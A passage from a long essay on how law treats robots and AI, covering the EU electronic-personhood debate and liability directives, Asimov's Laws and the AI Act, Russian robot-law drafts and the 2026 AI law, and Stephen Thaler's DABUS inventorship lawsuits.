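With electronic personhood and a fund, she would look up the robot's number in the register and claim from its fund. Presumably she would have to prove only that the robot injured her. Under paragraph 52, a court could not reduce her compensation for the ribs merely because a machine had cracked them, although the fund's limit could apply to the glasses. If the fund is too small, it is unclear who would owe her the rest. The draft applied the limit only to property damage, but the final paragraph 59 omits that qualification while still offering limited liability to those who pay into the fund.

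The revised Product Liability Directive applies if the robot came onto the market on or after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable for a defective product, and a court assessing the defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that still controls the software cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later. The court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as records of the earlier lifts, and will presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume the defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the woman shows that her account is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer. She can also claim for the glasses, because the new directive abolished the old 500-euro threshold for property damage.

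She would probably win. The manufacturer may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science at the time, unless her country has removed this defence. National law still governs any claim against the home for carelessness. A robot that the home bought in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, so two identical robots in the same home may fall under different laws for years.

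### "Distorted by science fiction"

Nathalie Nevejans, who teaches law at the University of Artois in France, was a strong critic of electronic persons. Her study for the committee, finished in October 2016, noted that a company acts through human beings. She argued that if a human also acts for the robot, making the robot a person is an elaborate way of reaching that human. If nobody does, the law would be relying on a machine without a will of its own to take part in legal life. She also thought personhood would bring rights, and asked whether a farm robot could then demand leave or a care robot a salary. She preferred to compensate victims through insurance, perhaps combined with a fund.

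Nevejans wrote that supporters of the idea had "a fanciful vision of the robot" taken from novels and films. She gave no evidence about any particular supporter, and Delvaux's account of RoboLaw suggests the idea had a different source. Her argument about insurance, like the Expert Group's later objection, did not depend on blaming fiction. Her own study was speculative in places. She wanted strict control of research that might make robots conscious, because she thought conscious robots could destroy humanity, and she explained South Korea's robot law partly by the friendliness of *Astro Boy*.

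Her criticism of Parliament's use of Asimov was sounder. His Laws are deliberately vague, because vagueness makes better plots, and they govern robots, so Parliament misread them when it addressed them to manufacturers. Parliament received this advice before the vote but kept the recital on the Laws. It did remove the reference to self-awareness, which she had also criticized. She wanted the phrase "robots' liability" banned too, and the resolution refers instead to liability for damage caused by robots.

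In 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter to the Commission, which she said in a text published by SIDO Lyon (2018) was modelled on "Elon Musk's" letter. Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 expert signatories, and by 8 June there were 257. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes the letter's technical objection, that the proposal overrated "even the most advanced robots" and relied on a picture of them that fiction and sensational press reports had distorted. Gizmodo quotes the legal objection, that a robot whose legal status was modelled on that of a natural person would hold human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

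Delvaux replied that Parliament had asked for a study of the consequences, not for the status itself. According to Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she thought the experts had read only part of her report, and said she preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. She had been more open to the idea in 2016, when she told Weng that an "e-personality" might be a way forward, though only as a second step after self-driving cars and drones. Nextgov's *The EU Is Exploring Legal Personhood for Robots* (2017) reports that she had already insisted the text was not a science-fiction thought experiment. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports that she ruled out any attempt to treat robots like humans.

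Delvaux's side has the better argument on rights, because a legislature can choose which rights a new kind of person gets, as it does with companies. The resolution had also dropped the word "rights" from the clause, so the letter's objection about rights applies more to the 2016 draft than to the text that Parliament adopted. The critics had the better argument on whether the status would be useful. The Latvian member Andrejs Mamikins, explaining his vote in the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017), defended it as a way to compensate victims when nobody could fully attribute responsibility to humans. But compulsory insurance would do that too, and nobody on Delvaux's side explained what a victim would gain from adding the status.

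In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups in EU lawmaking, opposed any legal status for robots because of moral hazard, a risk that the critics' letter did not stress. If the robot bears the liability, its maker and user have less reason to be careful. The manufacturer of the care robot, for example, would lose only its contribution to the fund, however much harm the robot caused.

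### What became of the proposal

The AI strategy that the Commission published on 25 April 2018 proposed no legal status for robots, and the Expert Group's 2019 report found that liability did not require one. Parliament changed course in October 2020. Its resolution on civil liability for AI, which passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Axel Voss, the member in charge, proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. Other operators would be liable unless they could show that they were not at fault. The proposal covered software without a body. It also limited compensation for death or injury to two million euros, whereas the 2017 resolution had rejected reducing a victim's compensation because a machine was involved.

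The Commission took up only part of this. In September 2022 it proposed the revised Product Liability Directive together with an AI Liability Directive. The latter would have made it easier to sue people for careless use of AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, objected. The withdrawal matters little to the woman in the nursing home, who can sue the manufacturer, but it matters more to someone wrongly refused a loan by a program, because the Product Liability Directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not a missed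 loan.

The reform that succeeded owes little to the idea of electronic persons. *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), an article by Hogan Lovells lawyers that SCL published within two weeks of Parliament's vote, noted that the Commission had already begun consulting on whether the 1985 directive suited autonomous systems. It saw how to regulate the safety of robots before they go on sale as the more fundamental question, and the EU later regulated AI in general that way.

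### Asimov and the AI Act

Some scholars have recently found echoes of the Three Laws in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses. The act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, much as the First Law protects humans from injury. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar, which recalls the Second Law's duty of obedience. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand errors and attacks, as the Third Law requires a robot to protect itself.

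The AI Act resembles Asimov's Laws less in its details, which is where borrowing would show. It has no ranking like that of the Laws, and it does not require a system to refuse a harmful command or to rescue anyone. Article 15 protects the people who rely on a system, not the system itself, so a provider may scrap the system whenever it likes. All the duties fall on companies and public bodies. Parliament read Asimov's Laws this way in 2017, but product safety law had already worked this way for decades.

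The AI Act's recitals refer to the ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019 and to Parliament's October 2020 request for ethical principles, not to the resolution that quoted Asimov. The stop button has a more ordinary precedent in the EU's 2006 machinery directive, which required most machines to have an emergency stop.

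## Russia: from the Grishin draft to the 2026 AI bill

In December 2016 the law firm Dentons announced Russia's first draft law on robots under a headline that began "Lawyers and science fiction". Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov, two of its lawyers in St Petersburg, had written the draft for Grishin Robotics, the company of Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of the internet group Mail.Ru. They proposed a new chapter of the Civil Code on robot-agents, machines that would hold property and make contracts in their own names. The European Parliament voted on electronic persons two months after the announcement.

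Arkhipov and Naumov (2017) printed the draft's full text in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in Legal Context*. They called it a starting point for discussion that was not ready for parliament. Some journalists had overstated its status. Australasian Lawyer's *A law firm has composed a draft law for Russia* reported that the firm had helped a government prepare for a day once "the stuff of science fiction", and that the government hoped to enact the draft early the next year. The firm's client was a private company, not the government.

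Apart from the headline, fiction played almost no part in the draft. The authors' article mentions science fiction once, as the main place people now find descriptions of machines with a will of their own. Naumov opened a 2018 lecture, *Challenges to Law in the Age of the Digital Economy*, with Vladimir Odoevsky's novel *The Year 4338* (1837), in which friends' houses are linked by "magnetic telegraphs", but only as decoration.

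The draft's real model was company law. Article 48 of the Civil Code defines a legal entity as an organisation that has separate property, answers for its debts with that property, and can acquire rights and bear duties in its own name. Arkhipov and Naumov applied the same words to a robot. Their test for a dangerous robot repeats a phrase from a 2010 Supreme Court ruling about activities that people cannot fully control. They also relied on the legal fiction theory, which holds that a company is a creation of the legal order and need not resemble a human being. They were less careful with foreign scholarship. They counted Richards and Smart among the writers developing the idea of robot personality because the two had defined a robot as a "non-biological autonomous agent", although Richards and Smart wanted the law to treat robots as tools.

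### The robot-agent

Under the draft, a robot is a device that can act, determine its actions and assess their consequences from information about its surroundings, without full human control. It becomes a robot-agent after the manufacturer registers the model with the state, which is voluntary, and the owner then publicly declares that the particular machine has started work as a robot-agent. Until then, the law treats the robot's actions as those of its holder, meaning whoever lawfully uses it.

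| Article | Main rules |
|---|---|
| 127.1 | A robot-agent has separate property and answers for its debts with it. If the state strikes the model off the register, the owner becomes liable to third parties. |
| 127.2 | The holder may be a human being, a company or another robot-agent. If nobody can establish who the owner or holder is, the law looks to the last person or company whose position is beyond doubt. |
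| 127.3 | The owner and holder are liable for the robot-agent's acts up to the property they handed to it. They escape if they prove that the developer, manufacturer or maintenance firm was the cause, and that firm is liable without fault. |
| 127.4 | A robot-agent may represent its owner or holder if they declare this publicly and sign an entry in its information system. Otherwise it acts in its own name. |
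| 127.5 | The holder manages the robot by changing its software settings, in a role like that of a company's highest body. Anyone who alters the registered model must suspend the robot until the register is up to date. |
| 127.6 | Robot-agents may do only the kinds of business that the authorised state body permits. |
| 127.7 | A robot-agent looks after its own interests as far as its design allows, and must have an emergency signal for legal conflicts it cannot resolve. In court only its owner may speak for it. |
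| 127.8 | Industry bodies may write codes of conduct that bind owners, holders and the robot-agents themselves. Changes to the software can make the robots comply. |

Article 127.8 comes closest to Asimov, since the robot would follow the rule because it was programmed to. But a trade association would supply the rule's content, and the draft does not rank duties. Article 138 separately forbids people to build into civilian robots anything knowingly intended to harm humans. Like the British principles of 2010, it addresses the people responsible for the robot and does not cover military robots.

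Another clause excludes programs that make their own decisions but are not part of a separate device designed to act physically on its own. The grocer's ordering software would therefore remain a tool, however many contracts it made. This exclusion has a practical advantage, because machines are easier to count as persons than copies of a program. But the rules in Articles 127.1 to 127.7 are mostly about contracts, which a program can make just as well without a body, so a drafter interested mainly in commerce had little reason to start with physical machines.

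The rule on altering the model would also have caused trouble. If a software update counted as a change to the registered model, the owner would have had to stop the robot until the register was updated. A manufacturer's weekly updates would then have kept its customers' robots idle for much of the year.

### An order the robot cannot pay for

Suppose the grocer buys a stockroom robot that orders more goods when the shelves run low. The manufacturer has registered the model, and the grocer declares the machine a robot-agent and gives it 300,000 roubles. The robot then orders frozen fish for a million roubles. The wholesaler delivers the fish, but the robot cannot pay for it.

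The wholesaler first has to find out whose contract it is. It is the grocer's, and he owes the million, if he forgot to make the public declaration or had appointed the robot as his representative. If he only declared it a robot-agent, Article 127.4 presumes that the robot bought the fish for itself.

In that case the grocer is liable only up to the 300,000 roubles he handed over. The fish would probably also belong to the robot, so the wholesaler could try to seize it. But if the robot has passed the fish to the shop and customers have eaten it, the wholesaler is 700,000 roubles short while the grocer has the takings. A company's creditors can use insolvency law against owners who strip its assets in this way. The draft allows courts only to apply the rules on a company's highest body by analogy, which might or might not be enough.

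The wholesaler might also recover the whole sum from the manufacturer. If a software defect caused the absurd order, Article 127.3 makes the manufacturer liable regardless of fault, and the limit in that article refers only to what the owner and holder handed over. But the article relies on the owner and holder to prove the manufacturer's part, and the grocer, with at most 300,000 roubles at stake, may have little reason to do so.

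The emergency signal would help most before delivery. A wholesaler who thinks a million roubles of fish is a lot for a corner shop can trigger it, which suspends the dealings until a human or corporate owner or holder steps in. But the wholesaler has to pay for the resulting losses if the signal turns out to be unjustified, so a cautious wholesaler would probably telephone the grocer or ask for the money in advance instead.

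Russian law requires a limited company to have at least 10,000 roubles of capital, which is a small sum. The draft set no minimum for robot-agents and did not require owners to publish how much property they had transferred to them, though it left the content of the public declaration to a later law. The wholesaler therefore cannot measure the risk that the robot's separate property creates for him. The grocer benefits because he can trade through the robot and lose no more than he put in, but he could already have limited his losses in this way by setting up a company.

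The draft treated a robot-agent that injured someone as property and made its holder liable under Article 1079 of the Civil Code, whereas the European Parliament wanted electronic persons to pay for the damage they caused. Article 1079 covers a "source of increased danger", such as a car, and makes the holder pay even when not at fault. If the court classed the delivery robot as such a source, the passer-by with the broken hip could claim the full amount from the grocer.

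She could lose this protection through Article 127.2, which allows one robot-agent to hold another. If the grocer arranged for the stockroom robot to hold the delivery robot, the stockroom robot would apparently be the liable party, and her compensation would have to come from whatever money it had left after buying the fish. Arkhipov and Naumov did foresee robots that hold robots and made the holding machine liable without fault, but that would be little help to her if the machine had no money.

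### The Model Convention

Naumov's next project did borrow from Asimov. Early in 2017, he and Andrei Neznamov, another Dentons lawyer, set up Robopravo, a research centre on robot regulation, and Dentons (2017) announced a cooperation agreement with it that September. In November the centre's bulletin published a *Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Neznamov and Naumov, 2017), which was meant as a basis for international rules. DroneLife counts 42 rules in the convention and traces them to existing proposals, including the European Parliament's robotics charter and the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others had drawn up at a conference in California that year.

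The same bulletin reprinted a report by the news outlet RBC that a committee of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, would consider the convention in the first half of 2018. The committee's chairman, Sergei Zhigarev, sat on the centre's expert council. A representative of the centre told RBC that the Grishin draft had prompted the convention but that the two texts hardly overlapped. They do overlap at Article 29 of the convention, which lets robots take part in commerce as independent persons, and own other robots, wherever national law expressly allows it.

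The convention's preamble warns that many people get their ideas about intelligent robots mainly from mass culture, often from Asimov's Laws alone, and may therefore wrongly assume that all developers will build the Laws into their machines. Yet the convention contains its own version of the Laws, mostly in Article 8.

| Asimov's Laws | Model Convention |
|---|---|
| A robot may not injure a human being. The later Zeroth Law adds humanity. | Intelligent robots must not harm a human being or humanity (Article 8). |
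| A robot may not let a human being come to harm by doing nothing. | Intelligent robots must not allow harm through inaction (Article 8). People must also stop a robot from harming somebody if they can do so without risk to their own life or health (Article 24). |
| Only the Zeroth Law overrides the First. | Harm is allowed if it is forced, justified and helps to prevent greater harm (Article 8). |
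| In *The Naked Sun*, the First Law covers only harm that the robot is aware of. | What counts as harm depends on the information the robot has (Article 8). |
| A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. | No duty to obey. Humans must be able to control robots as far as is possible and justified (Article 15), and robots that physically interact with people without direct human control must have a "red button" (Article 17). |
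| A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first two Laws. | No duty on the robot. Robots must have protection against intruders (Article 12). |
| No duties for makers. | Makers must design robots so that they can follow the convention (Article 21), and are responsible by default for whether they do (Article 28). |

Asimov's fiction was the template for this article. The clause on inaction, the addition of humanity and the limit to what the robot knows all appear in his stories, and two lawyers who name him in their preamble are unlikely to have arrived at the same combination independently. The article doesn't quite contradict the preamble, which objects to the public's belief that the Laws are already in the machines. But it keeps the clause on inaction, which the British principles had dropped.

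Article 8's main improvement on Asimov's wording is an exception that allows a smaller harm if it prevents a greater one. Without it, a surgical robot could not make the first cut, because cutting injures the patient. Russian law gives people a similar defence, called extreme necessity. A person who uses it has to justify the choice to a court afterwards, but a robot would have to make the comparison itself. Article 8 has no rule for comparing harms to different people, so a robot could push one pedestrian under a tram to save two others.

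Other articles limit this licence, but inconsistently. Article 7 forbids creating robots that can purposefully harm humans on their own initiative, "unless otherwise established" by the convention, and Article 8 seems to create such an exception. Article 14 requires direct human control whenever a highly dangerous robot's design and purpose mean that it may harm someone. The convention lists medical robots and self-driving vehicles as highly dangerous. Under Article 14, a surgeon would therefore have to guide a surgical robot's cut, which would leave little need for the exception in Article 8.

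The definition of harm has the same gap as Asimov's reworded First Law, so Article 8 would not help the woman whom the delivery robot never noticed. Article 9 would help her more, because it requires that a process involving robots pose no greater risk to people's life and health than the same process without them. She could compare the robot's accident record with that of human couriers. Article 16, which like Article 9 does not draw on Asimov, would give investigators the evidence by requiring robots to keep a "black box" record of their actions.

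Neznamov and Naumov went further than the European Parliament in warning of dangers to humanity. Parliament had dropped its sentence on human control and survival nine months earlier, but they wrote that nobody can rule out catastrophic consequences for the human race from the mass use of robots and AI. Article 30 forbids developers to disregard the view that AI carries existential risks, and Article 31 requires them to presume that an AI technology is dangerous until proven otherwise. Article 31 sets no procedure for this, such as a test or an authority to judge the proof. Its safety rule nevertheless covers software without a body and does not depend on Asimov.

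The bulletin itself showed the influence it warned about. Its first "illustration" of how far robotics had come was the humanoid robot Sophia on the cover of *Elle* magazine. Sophia's conversation was heavily scripted, and the example could only strengthen the impression that robots had become a kind of person. The Duma never made the convention law.

### A judge on masks and ships

In *Could Robot be a Legal Subject?* (2018), Gadis Gadzhiev, a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court, and the legal scholar Elena Voinikanis defend the general idea of robot personhood. They start from the Latin word *persona*, which first meant an actor's mask. The Russian jurist Gabriel Shershenevich translated it as "person" in the first edition of his textbook and as "mask" in a later one. Roman lawyers spoke of bearing or keeping a *persona*, not of being one. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis argue that European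 jurists began to treat the mask and its wearer as the same thing only in the nineteenth century, so a robot's lack of a human mind does not disqualify it from legal personhood.

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis find many legal persons that are not human. German jurists could treat an inheritance as a legal person before anyone had accepted it. Indian courts recognise Hindu idols as persons, with a human guardian to act for them, and in 2000 India's Supreme Court extended this status to the holy book of the Sikhs. Some countries treated ships as persons. The American scholar Bryant Smith explained in 1928 that this gave courts a way to control a ship's owner, though it did not change how the ship behaved.

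They follow the philosopher John Dewey and the judge Richard Posner in defining legal personality by its effects and weighing its costs and benefits. They apply this approach to a drone that injures someone because of behaviour it learned by itself, which may be extremely hard to trace to the manufacturer or the owner. Personhood would be worthwhile if it brought compensation in such cases, but they admit that its value becomes doubtful if the robot cannot pay. They suggest that future robots could be a special type of legal entity, a category that in Russia already includes Cossack societies and peasant farms, or "quasi-subjects" that the law treats as persons for some purposes.

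Gadzhiev and Voinikanis's examples support the conclusion less well than they seem to. An idol may own a temple's endowment, and a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay the claims against it, but a delivery robot's resale value would not cover a hip operation for someone it injured. The money would have to come from insurance, which they mention as a solution and which works without personhood.

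They also replied to Nevejans's charge that supporters of robot personhood took their picture of robots from fiction, saying that it applied equally to her because recent films repeatedly show merciless robots defeating humanity. The reply is fair, given her own fear of conscious robots. They also rejected her argument about robots' rights, because a robot could be a person for just a single purpose.

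Gadzhiev and Voinikanis found little to worry about in the Dentons draft because they took its robot-agents to be fairly simple programs of the kind businesses had used for decades. But the draft excludes those programs unless they are part of a separate device.

### From the 2020 Concept to the 2026 law

In August 2020 the Russian government adopted a Concept for regulating AI and robotics until 2024. The Ministry of Economic Development drafted it, according to Made in Russia's *The Russian Federation has created a concept for the regulation*. The Concept was a plan for future legislation and did not itself bind developers. Under its principles, AI should not harm people, should stay under human control and should not unlawfully manipulate anyone's behaviour. *Such conclusions can be drawn if we analyze the latest changes*, an article on a games website, likened these principles to Asimov's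 Laws.

The Model Convention is a closer match. The Concept recommends restricting systems that can purposefully harm people on their own initiative, which is almost the wording of the convention's Article 7. It has nothing like the duty to rescue in Article 8, the convention's most Asimovian article. If Asimov influenced the government's text at all, he did so through two lawyers. On liability, the Concept proposes further work on compensation without fault and mentions insurance and compensation funds as possible ways to pay victims.

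Interest in the Laws outlasted the Concept. In 2024, Surov published a critique of the Laws, and the AI industry proposed legally non-binding principles for general-purpose robots.

On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a bill on the use of AI and invited comments until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*. Article 11 would make developers, operators and service owners liable for a harmful result only if they knew, or should have known, that the system could produce it. They would not be liable if they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent the result and had obeyed the law. If several were at fault, each would be liable in proportion to its fault.

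Evgeny Sukhanov, a professor of civil law at Moscow State University, attacked this article in *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization* (Sukhanov, 2026). He argued that AI fits the Supreme Court's description of a source of increased danger because people cannot fully control it, so its lawful holder should pay even for accidental harm. The bill purported to follow existing law but replaced strict liability with liability based on fault. It also replaced joint liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the people who harmed her, with liability for separate shares.

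The difference could be large for the passer-by. Under Article 1079 as Sukhanov reads it, she could collect from the robot's holder by proving that it broke her hip. Under the March bill, she would have to show what the developer and the operator should have known about the navigation system and sue each for its share, and she would get nothing if both had been careful.

Sukhanov's rule may be too broad, because it would also cover a program that only corrects spelling, which poses little danger. The Grishin draft was narrower. It classed a robot as a source of increased danger only if its design or software made harm more likely because people could not fully control it.

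In his view, almost the only merit of the March bill was that it did not make AI a legal person. He argued that a participant in civil law needs property of its own to answer for its debts, and an AI has none. His objection did not rest on AI's lack of consciousness. He suspected that developers and users promoted legal personhood for AI to shift their own liability onto the machine. The property argument fails against the Grishin draft, whose robot-agents would have had property, but his suspicion fits that draft well. Under it, the grocer with the frozen fish could lose no more than 300,000 roubles because the machine was a legal person.

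Sukhanov blamed the idea of AI as a person on laymen who hear the word "intelligence" and forget the word "artificial". He did not mention science fiction when he made this point. He even saw a trace of the same tendency to humanise AI in the bill's references to "training" it, though "training" is a standard technical term and nothing in Article 11 depended on the word.

On 23 April a presidential council on civil legislation declined to support the bill, and the government then rewrote it. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported in June that the new version had only 13 articles, focused on supporting large Russian models, and left liability for AI's results to later regulations. The new bill no longer contained what Sukhanov had objected to, but it did not include the strict liability he wanted either.

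The bill is now law. The Duma passed it on 8 July 2026, and the Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 17 July. Vesti's *Putin signed a law laying the legal basis for AI* (2026) reported the president's signature on 26 July. According to Izvestia (2026), the law was to take effect in September, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027.

The law governs large foundation models, which are general-purpose programs with at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The bill defined these models as programs that perform intellectual tasks at or above the human level. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the law creates two categories, "sovereign" models with only Russian components and "national" models that may include open foreign components. Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". This last condition places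 moral limits on a machine's conduct, as Asimov's Laws do, but the values are those of the Russian state and the duty to comply falls on developers.

Over ten years, the Russian proposals shifted their focus from robots to software. The Grishin draft excluded software that was not part of a device, while the 2026 law excludes smaller models, even when they control a machine. A delivery robot that navigates with a small neural network falls outside the new law, so a Russian court would have to decide an injured passer-by's claim under the Civil Code, whose rule on sources of increased danger dates back to 1922.

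## Stephen Thaler's lawsuits for a machine inventor and author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from St Charles, Missouri, argued in court that existing law already allowed a machine to be an inventor, whereas the Russian drafters and the European Parliament wanted legislators to change the law. Since 2018 he has sought patents for two inventions that he credits to his AI system DABUS. The Artificial Inventor Project, which runs the campaign, counts filings in 18 jurisdictions. He also tried to register a US copyright in a picture, listing a machine as its author.

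### A "sentient" machine without rights

DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". It grew out of an idea Thaler patented in the 1990s, in which random disturbances make a trained neural network produce variations on what it has learned, and another network picks out the variations worth keeping. Thaler has claimed that DABUS is sentient in some sense, and in 2021 he published a paper called "Vast Topological Learning and Sentient AGI". Thaler brought the lawsuits himself, although the name and the headlines might have suggested the case Solum had imagined, in which an AI sues its owner for its freedom.

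The project behind the lawsuits says that DABUS, Thaler's machine, is not a person and has no rights, including property rights. Thaler wanted the patents for himself, as the machine's owner. The project says it named DABUS as the inventor because a false statement about inventorship can be a crime in the United States and Canada, and because it would be unfair to human inventors if people took credit for inventive work they had not done. It also argues that patents on machine-made inventions would encourage people to build inventive systems, publish the results and pay to bring them to market.

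Thaler and his lawyers, including Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, planned the filings as test cases. They started in Britain because its patent office can examine an invention before the applicant names the inventor. One application, from October 2018, was for a drinks container with a fractal wall whose pits and bulges let several containers lock together. The other, from November, was for an emergency light that flashes about four times a second in an irregular pattern meant to catch attention. Both passed the preliminary examination. In July 2019 Thaler told the office that the inventor was DABUS.

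In the statement he attached, Thaler accepted that a person who wrote a program for the particular problem, chose the data skilfully or recognised that the output was inventive might count as the inventor of something a machine produced. He denied that anyone had done any of these things. The office had no power to check this claim. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin pointed out that nobody had ever investigated whether DABUS really produced the inventions. The British judges therefore assumed, on Thaler's word, that the machine had worked alone.

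### Fruit from the tree

If DABUS has no rights, it has nothing to hand over to Thaler, so he needed another way to acquire the inventions. He relied on accession, an old rule of property law under which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. The argument ran as follows:

1. A farmer who owns a tree owns its fruit, and a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf.
2. Thaler owns DABUS, and DABUS produced the inventions.
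3. British law treats an invention as a kind of property even before there is a patent.
4. The Patents Act 1977 lets someone other than the inventor obtain a patent if a "rule of law" entitled that person to the invention when it was made.
5. Accession is such a rule, so the patents should go to Thaler.

Lord Kitchin found two faults in this. First, the act lists the people who may receive a patent, ends the list with the words "and to no other person", and requires anyone who is not the inventor to claim through the inventor, as an employer claims through an employee. Under the act an inventor is a natural person, so Thaler had nobody to claim through. Second, accession covers only tangible property that comes from other tangible property. DABUS had produced concepts and descriptions, and Lord Kitchin saw no principled basis for extending the rule to them.

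The project's list of examples also includes the bitcoin that a computer earns for its owner, which looks like a better comparison for Thaler than the calf because bitcoin, like an invention, isn't a physical object. But a miner gets the coin because the network's rules award it, and Thaler could point to no similar rule for ideas. Any number of people can also use the design of a container at once, which isn't true of a calf. A patent takes away everyone else's freedom to use the design, so Thaler was asking for much more than possession of what his machine had made.

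Accession would also have worked badly for people who don't own the machines they use. Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the grocer's delivery robot rents time on an AI developer's system and gets a new bumper design from it. The developer owns the "tree," so unless the contract said otherwise, it would own the design and every other customer's inventions too. Thaler avoided this problem because he had built DABUS, owned it and used it himself.

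In Canada, the patent office's appeal board also rejected the accession argument, Mondaq reports, and added that AI systems do not need incentives and would gain nothing from a patent. But Thaler never proposed to reward DABUS. The project's better point is that most of the cost of a new drug lies in clinical testing, and a company may not pay for the tests if any rival can copy the result. This is a reason to allow patents on what machines find, but it doesn't require calling the machine an inventor.

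### Nine decisions

Thaler first named DABUS as the inventor. After losing in several countries, he named himself, usually with a note about what DABUS had done. The table shows the main decisions, including the German and Swiss rulings summarised in *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), from the Boards of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO).

| Date | Where | Inventor named | Result for Thaler |
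|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | South Africa, patent office | DABUS | Won |
| 2021–2022 | Australia, Federal Court | DABUS | Won before one judge, lost on appeal |
| August 2022 | United States, Federal Circuit | DABUS | Lost |
| December 2023 | United Kingdom, Supreme Court | DABUS | Lost |
| June 2024 | Germany, Federal Court of Justice | Thaler, who prompted DABUS to generate the invention | Won |
| January 2025 | Japan, IP High Court | DABUS | Lost |
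| June 2025 | Switzerland, Federal Administrative Court | Thaler | Won |
| September 2025 | England, High Court | Thaler, with a statement that DABUS conceived the invention | Lost |
| February 2026 | European Patent Office | Thaler, with similar statements | Lost |

The South African patent made headlines as the world's first with an AI inventor. But South Africa checks only whether the papers are in order, not whether an invention deserves a patent, and no judge considered whether a machine could be an inventor. A week later Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted the machine as the inventor and its owner as the person entitled to the patent. An enlarged bench of the same court reversed that decision in April 2022, and the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal, according to Mallesons' *All systems down*.

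The US patent act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, took this to mean a human being. HGM Legal's *AI* reports that the lower-court judge had said AI might one day be sophisticated enough to count as an inventor, but that Congress would have to widen the law. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2023.

Japan's IP High Court found that the right to a patent arises only when a natural person makes the invention. It left the legislature to decide whether to allow patents for AI inventions, because the decision would require a broad assessment of their effect on the economy and industry (APAA 2025). The government's intellectual property programme for 2025 came out after the ruling (Yabe 2025, *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*). Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026. SOFTIC, a Japanese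 foundation that works on software law, hoped that legislation would settle the matter.

German judges also required a human inventor, but they made it easy to be one. A person qualifies if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if an AI system did most of the work, and neither the kind nor the intensity of the contribution is decisive. The court accepted Thaler's form, which noted that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, because the note had no legal effect. It rejected another version, which said that an artificial intelligence had "created" the invention, because that wording cast doubt on whether he was the inventor. The Swiss court found that Thaler was the inventor because he had supplied data, trained DABUS and recognised that its output was an invention. In his British statement, he had played down or denied these contributions.

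Thaler tried the same change in Britain, two days after his defeat in the Supreme Court. His new form named him as the inventor, but he attached a statement headed "A machine called 'DABUS' conceived of the present invention", in which he argued that he was not an inventor under traditional criteria. In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales held that the form was obviously defective on Thaler's own evidence. Thaler explained that his understanding of the law had changed, but not his belief about the facts. The judge replied that the Supreme Court had not changed what makes a human being an inventor.

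The European case ended in much the same way. The board held that inventions developed with AI can have a human inventor, since such a machine always needs some human input. It declined to decide how much input is enough, because Thaler's papers contradicted each other and the office could not tell whom he was naming. In January 2026 he submitted a form naming only himself, but the board refused to consider it because he could have filed it years earlier. The chairman of the examining division had twice invited him to submit another request, and he had declined both times.

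Thaler could probably have had his British patents too, at least as far as inventorship was concerned. During the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked the patent office's lawyer what would have happened if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. The lawyer answered that nothing would have happened, because the office doesn't check whether the person named made the invention. According to the judgment, the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to use DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

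As of March 2026, refusals were still under appeal in Canada, Brazil, South Korea, New Zealand and China, and the applications in India and Singapore were awaiting examination. In Canada, Thaler asked the Federal Court to declare DABUS an inventor and himself the owner of its inventions. In *Appeal Filed Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI*, Bennett Jones expected a hearing in the second half of 2026.

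### *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and the android's poem

In 2019 Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture of railway tracks running under an overgrown arch. He named the Creativity Machine, another of his AI systems, as its author, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused, and Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter. On 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

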